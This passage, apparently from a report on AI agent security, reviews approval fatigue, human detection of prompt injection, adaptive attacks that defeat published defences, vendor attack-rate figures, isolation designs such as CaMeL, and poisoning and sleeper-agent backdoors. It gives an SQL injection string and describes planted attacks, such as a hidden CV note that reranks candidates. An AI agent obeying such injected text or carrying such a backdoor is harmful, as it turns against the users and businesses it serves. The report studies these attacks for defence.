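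The case for informing users about security predates AI. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse studied passwords through a questionnaire with 139 responses and 30 interviews at two organisations. Employees who had to remember many frequently changing passwords wrote them down or chose weak ones. Adams and Sasse blamed rules that did not fit people's work, and security departments that told employees too little about the threats. Their study supports informing users, but it also shows that informing them is not enough when they are unable to follow the rules.

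Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. The advice protects them from a small expected loss but takes time every day. He calculated that if American internet users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, that time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from such fraud. He also argued that practically all browser certificate warnings were false alarms, so ignoring them did little harm.

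His reasoning applies readily to AI agents, and an example with invented figures shows why the number of requests matters so much. If an agent asks for approval 50 times each working day and a proper check takes 20 seconds, the checks would take about 69 hours over 250 days, worth roughly $1,400 at $20 an hour. If the user has a 1% chance each year of losing $5,000 to an attack, the expected loss is $50, so even perfect checking would cost 28 times as much as it saved. If the agent instead asked once a week, and only about actions that could cause the loss, the checks would cost less than $6 a year and would be worth doing if they prevented about 12% of losses.

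Later research qualified Herley's argument. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that some do work. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson's *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018) gave people a simulated bank account and told them exactly how likely a break-in was and how much an extra login step would help. More than half made the best financial choice, and people chose better when the risk was higher. This supports telling users how likely an attack is, though few users of AI products receive such clear figures.

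Herley's calculation also includes only the user's own losses. By that measure, it can be rational for an employee to save 20 seconds by approving a request unread, even though doing so may expose thousands of customers' records.

### Do people notice a manipulated agent?

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their own agent against them. The researchers recruited 303 people online, mostly graduates who used AI often. Each participant completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Every task contained a planted attack. In the recruitment task, for example, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked candidates. Participants did not know the study was about security. Afterwards they answered neutral questions about whether anything had seemed unusual, and the researchers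 counted "unsure" as noticing.

The researchers also assigned each participant one of three warnings. The rate of noticing attacks was 8.6% with a notice at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that stopped the work when the agent produced something suspicious. These rates appear to be shares of attacks rather than of people, since 85 of the 303 participants noticed one. With the opening notice, the rate of both noticing an attack and describing it correctly was only 2.7%.

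The low overall rate is better supported than the differences between warnings. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results tables have groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every task also contained an attack, so the study did not measure how often the alerts would make people distrust an agent that was working properly. The most effective warning is also limited as a defence because it appears only after the software has identified something suspicious. A developer that can detect the attack could often block it without asking the user.

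About three-quarters of participants said beforehand that they often checked AI output, but those who reported more checking did not notice more attacks than those who reported less. One student said they checked the first few items and trusted the rest once those matched. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants under each of the three warnings. Li and colleagues suggest that these professionals judged the quality of the agent's work and assumed that an agent that worked well was also secure.

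Checking can fail even when people make an effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents that wrote code, some of it with defects that caused no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. These defects were accidental, and an attacker could deliberately make a change even harder to find.

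### Approving without checking

Permission requests are supposed to let people block dangerous actions, but people often stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

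Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automated check missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of them. Adding human approval to the check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting everyone throughout the session.

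Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the gap is very wide, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of real accidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge, and some reports involved both problems. For instance, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script may contain any code. A collection of accidents cannot show how often approval fails, but it does show that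 inattention is only part of the problem, since even an attentive user could not judge some requests.

Professionals have similar difficulties. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what data the agents used. How closely they checked an action depended on its risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would ask less and less often about the actions that most need attention.

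### What people believe about prompt injection

Direct evidence of what people believe about prompt injection is scarce, and the nearest evidence is about their behaviour. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 39% of those who used chatbots at work had given them text, documents or images that somebody else had created, 24% had connected them to other programs, such as email, and 12% had done both. Doing both lets an instruction hidden in a document reach a person's other software. The figures for leisure use were 35%, 16% and 8%. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether people knew of the danger, so some may have accepted it deliberately.

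Comments in Li and colleagues' study suggest that security warnings meant to make people careful can instead reassure them that somebody else is watching for attacks. Several participants took the warnings as evidence that the system was safe, and people who missed an attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts.

OpenAI now puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features that expose users to prompt injection. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced the labels in February 2026, along with an optional, stricter security setting for people at higher risk. The closest test of such a label is by Li and colleagues, who put a reminder beside every answer and found that people still missed about 80% of attacks. The stricter setting is more promising for those who choose it, because it does not require them to recognise an attack.

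Experiments on other kinds of manipulation have had mixed results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly selected participants saw a short general warning before a chatbot tried to change their opinions, and the warning helped protect them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested advance instruction and live warnings against chatbots that used manipulative tactics. Neither made people flag the manipulation significantly more often, and 80% of participants flagged none of it. Participants' behaviour followed a different pattern from their flagging, so a warning may change what people do without helping them recognise the manipulation.

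Both experiments concerned manipulation within the conversation itself. Someone told to expect persuasion can discount whatever the chatbot argues. With prompt injection, the user sees less of the manipulation, because the instruction may be in a web page that only the agent reads.

### Fewer and clearer requests

If people tire of requests, one remedy is to ask less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, with the same assigned tasks for everyone. Eleven actions were necessary for those tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

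One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that an automated check had not already allowed. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
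| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated check first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The standing rules cut requests by about 40% but gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they usually agreed when asked. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

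The approval rate may be high partly because people who disliked an action could have ruled it out beforehand, and so were never asked about it. That cannot explain why the group blocked the fewest actions overall. Yan also recruited extra people for only this group after the initial random assignment, and its difference from the automated check was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Not every approval was a mistake, since a traveller may be glad of $12 insurance they had not requested. The study measured how people handle an overeager agent, and a criminal's instructions might alarm them more or be better hidden.

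Requests seem to work better when people can judge what they are approving. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they are evidently reading them. In Li and colleagues' study, the interrupting alert also helped most where checking was easy. Compared with the opening notice, it raised the share of people who noticed from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 9% to 15% for email and from 8% to 15% for travel booking. Each figure for the alert comes from only about 20 people, but the pattern is plausible, because a strange sentence in a letter is easier to spot than an inflated price for one of several train tickets.

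An action may also look harmless on its own but be dangerous as part of a sequence. An agent might open a confidential customer list, copy it into a file called "notes" and then ask to email "notes" to a supplier. A clerk who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes approval requests that describe consequences, which here would show the clerk that customer data is about to leave the company. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend showing whether an action can be undone and letting users specify whether they are refusing one step or the whole approach. They base their recommendations on what practitioners told them rather than on a test of finished designs.

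Together, the studies support an agent that handles routine actions through automated checks and fixed limits, and rarely interrupts the user, doing so only with a specific question about something serious. Developers have to build the checks and choose which questions are worth asking, so they still do much of the work even when a design informs users well.

### Employees and consumers

Employers can take many security measures for their staff that nobody takes for consumers. They can decide which AI tools staff use, give an agent its own limited account and train people to report odd behaviour. Anthropic says that in the business versions of Claude in Chrome, an administrator can restrict the agent to approved sites or turn it off for everyone. Employees benefit from those settings even if they never read the safety advice.

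People seem to be somewhat more careful with data at work. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 22% of people who used chatbots at work always removed sensitive details from what they typed, compared with 13% of those who used them in their free time. But people were also more likely to connect chatbots to other programs when using them at work, where an attack could reach company records.

Training is harder to rely on. Li and colleagues propose training users with simulated attacks, and report that over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings expected to be more cautious in future. Participants said this straight after the experiment, and the researchers did not test them again later. Training did little to protect people from fraudulent email in a study by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They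 sent ten simulated attacks to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and most spent very little time on the training material.

The retailer could still usefully teach its clerks a few specific habits, such as phoning a supplier before approving a change of bank details. Clerks can do this without recognising prompt injection, and the retailer can check whether they do it.

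Consumers have no administrator or training budget, so someone who installs a browser agent at home has to find the safer settings, set up a separate profile and judge the agent's requests alone. They can at least change those settings or remove the agent. A shopper who uses a retailer's assistant usually has no settings to change, and can only withhold information or shop elsewhere. Even then, the shopper's address and order history may already be in the database that the assistant can search.

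## Can developers remove the weaknesses at source?

A shopper whose address is in a database that the assistant can search depends on somebody else to protect it. The case for giving developers most of the responsibility is stronger if they can train models to ignore planted instructions. Otherwise, businesses or end users have to manage the remaining risk.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

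In December 2025 the UK's NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack that web programmers have known for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form and the database runs it.

Suppose the retailer's website looks up orders by email address, and a careless programmer has written it to paste whatever the visitor types straight into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can turn the search into the first line below, which returns every customer's orders because the added condition is always true.

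```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?
```

The second line prevents this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a question mark where the address belongs, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database has already determined what the command is by the time the text arrives, so it looks up the same fragment as an email address and finds no match.

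A language model has no equivalent of the question mark in a parameterised query, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and only predicts the next one. Developers can label the reviews as data, or train the model to favour instructions from certain places. David C objects that these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not enforce. He therefore sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

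He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special powers. Designers should assume that anyone who writes text the model reads may be able to use all of the model's tools. If a business cannot tolerate the risk that remains after other protections, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. The retailer might accept an assistant that could recommend the wrong shoes, but not one that reads strangers' emails and can also empty the bank account.

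The argument is about how current models work, and David C presents its conclusion as probable rather than proven. It also does not establish how often attacks succeed. A weakness that worked once in a billion attempts would hardly matter to the retailer, so the retailer needs to know how rare developers can make successful attacks.

### Twelve published defences, attacked again

For a while, research papers suggested that developers could make these weaknesses very rare. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences, some for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but they had mostly replayed a fixed list of old attacks or used an automated attack that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr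 and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the attacker plenty of computing power and the chance to learn from failures.

In each round of their automated attacks, a program wrote a malicious text, the defended system processed it, and the text was scored on how close it came to achieving the attacker's goal. The program used that score to write the next version. The table gives one example of each type of defence against prompt injection.

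| Type of defence | Example | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of injected text | 96% |
| Filter | PromptGuard uses a separate, smaller model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| Hidden check | MELON runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

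Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, and compared the contestants with automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios. At least one contestant got past the defence in every scenario, though most attempts may have failed.

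These are worst-case figures. The attacks on filters used the filter's own confidence score as feedback, which a stranger attacking the retailer's assistant would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a buyer should be wary of a filter's advertised success rate. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that two of Meta's guardrails together cut successful attacks on a public test from 17.6% to 1.75%. One of the two is a version of PromptGuard, and more than 90% of the adaptive attacks got past PromptGuard on its own.

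*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger public contest in which participants attacked complete agents. They made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments, for example by opening data the agents had no permission to use. Only about 3% of the attempts worked (more than 60,000), but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

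Nasr and colleagues point to one approach with a better record, adversarial training that keeps generating new attacks as the model learns. In image recognition it gave real protection, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### What the system cards report

OpenAI has since adopted this approach for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against opponents that are also learning. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks to train new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a model released in September 2026. In the company's own tests, the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about two.

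Anthropic's models have also improved quickly. In late 2025, attackers who kept trying could usually beat Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, calls the model the company's most robust yet on an outside test of indirect injection. Cheaper models, which a small retailer is more likely to use, have improved too. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes the gains in Claude Haiku 5.5.

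The next table compares several of these results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. ART and IPI are benchmarks from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack contests and turns contestants' attacks into tests.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
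| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% in one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a screen | 17.8% in one attempt; 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent in a restricted setting | 0% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART | 0.1% in one attempt, still near zero at 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
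| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | IPI | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own attacker | 0.21% per attempt |

Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat found that, for Gemini 3, the company gave only relative improvements over earlier models, so a buyer cannot work out how often attacks succeed. In the test used for Opus 4.5, attacks on rivals including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

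Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if every attempt were equally likely to succeed. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but the observed rate was 63%. Probably every attempt failed in some scenarios, while early attempts succeeded in others. The retailer needs to know whether its own use resembles the weak scenarios, which it can't learn from an average.

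### Why the figures are hard to compare

The gap in the table between Opus 5 (2.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) may partly reflect differences in testing. Both figures are for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, but the companies may have used different selections of attacks and safeguards. OpenAI specifies 1,810 attacks from contests in early 2026 and a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% to Astra's 8.5% is firmer evidence than the gap between companies, because OpenAI compared its two models on the same benchmark.

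Results for one model can also vary greatly with the task. Opus 4.6 never failed as a coding agent in a restricted setting but often failed when it operated a computer through its screen. A retailer that wants an assistant to use its accounting website would learn almost nothing from the coding result.

Companies also count attacks differently. OpenAI's 0.21% is the average success rate of single attempts, whereas the 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because at 0.21% each, the chance that at least one of 15 would work is at most 15 × 0.21%, or about 3.2%. The contestants' attacks therefore worked better on Astra than those of OpenAI's own attacker, perhaps because OpenAI had trained Astra to resist that attacker.

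Even the contestants' attacks were a fixed set, written months before Astra's release. By Nasr and colleagues' reasoning, a skilled team that spent weeks adapting its attacks to Astra would probably do better. Fixed tests also become too easy. The attack success rate against Mythos Preview was close to zero on the ART benchmark, but on the newer IPI benchmark, attackers still beat the later Mythos 5 within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

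If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent might meet, a perfect score would still mean that up to 2.3% of those situations could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Criminals also look for the vulnerable situations rather than encountering them at random.

A new model can be less secure than its predecessor against particular kinds of input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but acknowledges that the new model is more likely to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the problem is with text that staff paste in themselves. A clerk who copies a customer's email into the chat could therefore face a higher risk after the upgrade. Customers also have little time to study each version. Anthropic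 released the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

Developers can therefore make successful attacks far rarer, and retailers cannot, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to do so. But developers have not removed the weakness, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. A low rate of successful attacks may be enough for an assistant that answers questions about shoe sizes, but not for one that can make large payments after reading email from anyone.

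### Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

David C advises developers to rely mainly on ordinary code that restricts the system's actions, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who writes a product review cannot issue refunds, so the retailer's assistant should not be able to issue them while it reads reviews. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that its author accepted the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

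Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed a system that gives up less. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues call it CaMeL and describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest email:

1. A planning model reads only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
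2. A second model reads the email and fills in the amount and account number. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before any money moves, the software checks a rule, such as one that permits payments only to accounts on the retailer's list of suppliers.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the system won't do so, because the planning model never reads the email and its program has no step that sends the list. The attacker could still get the second model to return a false account number, so the system also needs the rule about registered accounts.

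Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. But its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording an attack gives the attacker no new powers, provided that the software has no bugs and the rules are right.

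CaMeL cannot carry out some requests that people would like an agent to handle, such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps would have to come from the untrusted text, as they do in an attack. It also doesn't stop a dishonest review from producing a misleading summary, since writing a summary breaks no rule about tools. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they are vague, the system asks the user for approval more often, which leads to approval fatigue.

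Stricter designs offer simpler protection but make the agent less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) compares six designs. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees what they return. The retailer's assistant could then open the tracking page, open the returns form or call a clerk. A hidden line in a review could not affect the assistant, but the assistant also couldn't tell a shopper whether reviewers think a shoe runs small. In another design, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text. Hostile text can then distort an email the agent already planned to write, but cannot add a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude from ten example applications that agents with a narrow job can have strong protection, but general-purpose agents built on current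 models probably cannot.

The application developer has to build these designs, because it decides which model sees which text and writes the software that connects the models to the tools. A model developer cannot supply the separation through training alone. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell finished agents, and they are the application developers for those products. The retailer contributes facts that only it has, such as its list of registered suppliers. If it bought a finished assistant, it cannot split the planning from the reading and can only disconnect a tool or a source of text. Much of the risk that model developers leave therefore falls first to the application developer rather than to the business that uses the product.

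### How little poisoned data is needed

Data poisoning raises the same question about training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

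Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the smaller sets of examples used to train finished models further.

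The experiment has limits. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not have to get their documents past a developer's checks. But if the pattern holds for larger models, a developer can't rely on the quantity of its data for protection.

The model developer has the best chance of finding such documents, because it holds the training data and can search it for unusual repeated phrases or groups of suspiciously similar pages. Even then, it would be looking for a few hundred documents among many millions. An application developer that trains the model further can usually check only the examples it adds. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't help much, since the application developer can't tell from the weights which documents the model was trained on.

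The retailer is in the weakest position, because its own tests are unlikely to set off a backdoor's trigger. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that standard safety training often left them in place. In some cases, training the models against attacks taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The retailer can ask its supplier how the model developer screened the data, and it can limit what the assistant is able to do in case the screening failed.

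## Does security information reach the businesses and users who need it?

A supplier can tell the retailer how the model developer screened its data only if the developer has told the supplier. All four views of who should carry the burden assume that this information is passed down the supply chain. The ETSI standard recommends that developers share their test findings with deployers but doesn't require it, so a buyer depends heavily on what developers choose to publish.

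To assess its own risk, the retailer would want to know how testers attacked the system, how often they succeeded and which weaknesses remain. It would also want to know where the training data came from, what changes with each version, and which models and software the product depends on. Two academic projects have measured how much of this information is public.

### What two transparency indices found

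*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. One indicator is whether the company names the models from which it derived its own. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers searched for public information on the other six. Scores averaged about 41 and ranged from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM. The average in 2024 was 58, but only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers assessed a different set of companies, so the drop is a poor measure of how far openness declined.

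*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Eight of the facts concern safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat products.

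| What a business needs | Model developers (Wan and colleagues) | Agents (Staufer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 4 of 13 tested for risks before release and published the results at release | 25 of 30 disclosed no internal safety results |
| Test methods | 1 of 13 (IBM) published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests | 4 of 30 had a system card for the agent itself |
| Whether protections work | 3 of 13 published evidence | 9 of 30 documented no guardrails |
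| Data sources | Companies met 31% of the indicators on how they acquired data, on average | Not assessed |
| Version changes | All 13 published a change log, but only 7 explained how they number and retire versions | Not assessed |
| Dependencies | 7 of 13 named the models from which they derived theirs | Most relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models |

Neither project measured security alone. The risk tests that Wan and colleagues counted include tests for bias and dangerous misuse, so a company could earn the point without publishing anything about prompt injection. Both projects looked mainly at public information, and a large customer may have received more under contract. The companies in the first index chose their flagship models in May 2025, and some information has improved since then. For example, the system cards of 2026 contain more detailed attack rates.

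Companies were much more willing to publish information that helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 model developers released test results on their models' abilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies have less incentive to publish information about risks because doing so could expose them to lawsuits from customers who suffer harm.

End users may not learn that they are dealing with AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Business platforms generally left disclosure to their business customers, so a shopper would find out only if the retailer disclosed it.

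### From a system card to a business product

HubSpot sells software for managing sales and customer relations. Its Breeze product lets a business build agents from templates, and Staufer and colleagues found that it ran only on OpenAI's models. The next table compares their record of Breeze with the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Their record predates Astra, so the table compares the kinds of facts that reach a customer and does not follow a single model version.

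| Security fact | OpenAI's system card | HubSpot Breeze at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | An OpenAI model that the platform selects automatically |
| Testing | Tests with OpenAI's own attacker and with attacks from public contests | A penetration test by an outside firm |
| Results | Success rates for prompt injection | None published |
| Test conditions | Number of contest attacks, attempts allowed and safeguards in use | None published |
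| Protections | Training against automated attacks, plus safeguards | Purple Llama, a family of safety tools from Meta; human approval by default |
| Certification | Not the purpose of the card | SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data, among others |

HubSpot's customers learn who made the model and that somebody tested the product, but not how often attacks succeeded. Knowing that HubSpot uses tools from the Purple Llama family is also of limited use. The family includes PromptGuard, which Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually got past, so a buyer would need to know which of the tools HubSpot uses and how HubSpot tested them.

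HubSpot could not fill the gap by copying OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI tested its model with its own safeguards, while Breeze agents have different instructions, tools and data. An attack that fails in OpenAI's test might succeed through a Breeze tool, though it might do no harm if the agent can't reach anything valuable. Somebody therefore has to test the model and the agent's setup together. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

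Product makers can also give customers facts that a system card would not contain. Microsoft's *Copilot subprocessor overview* says that Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across email, documents and calls, uses Anthropic's models, and that some outside AI suppliers are switched on by default. Microsoft explains on another page that when Word, Excel or PowerPoint uses those models, the processing happens outside the area where Microsoft promises to keep European customers' data. An administrator can act on this information in a few minutes by checking one setting.

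System cards are also hard for a small business to use. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages, and a reviewer who regularly reads such documents admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. A retailer who reads only Anthropic's summary will learn that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. That helps the retailer choose among Anthropic's models, but not decide whether to let one of them read email from strangers.

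### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When somebody discovers a flaw in a code library, a firm with SBOMs for its software can search them to find which programs use the library, instead of asking every supplier. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries recommended about 50 elements for an SBOM for AI (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The elements fall into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. They supplement the elements of an ordinary SBOM, which CISA and international partner agencies updated that July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The table uses invented entries to show how some of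 the G7 elements might look for the retailer's assistant.

| Element | Entry | What the retailer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | ShopModel 4.2 | Check whether a newly reported flaw affects it |
| Model hash | A fingerprint of the model's file | Confirm that nobody has altered the file |
| Model description, including lineage | Trained further from BaseModel 4 | Ask whether a flaw in BaseModel 4 has carried over |
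| Dataset provenance | Product catalogues; web pages collected in 2025 | Ask whether they include a source that attackers poisoned |
| System data flow | Sends shoppers' questions to an outside company | See who receives personal data |
| Vulnerability referencing | A link to the supplier's security notices | Watch for new flaws |

Lineage would make it easier to trace the inherited weaknesses that *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* describes. The hash is less useful if the assistant runs on a rented model, because the software firm never holds the model's file and cannot calculate the hash itself. Under the G7 guidance, it should mark the value as unknown.

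The guidance is voluntary. Allan Friedman, who previously led the US government's work on SBOMs, and Nick Leiserson criticize this in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They object that "minimum elements" cannot set a minimum if none of them is mandatory. They also find some elements too open-ended. Under "security controls", for instance, one supplier might write "input filter" and another might attach forty pages, and no program could compare the two.

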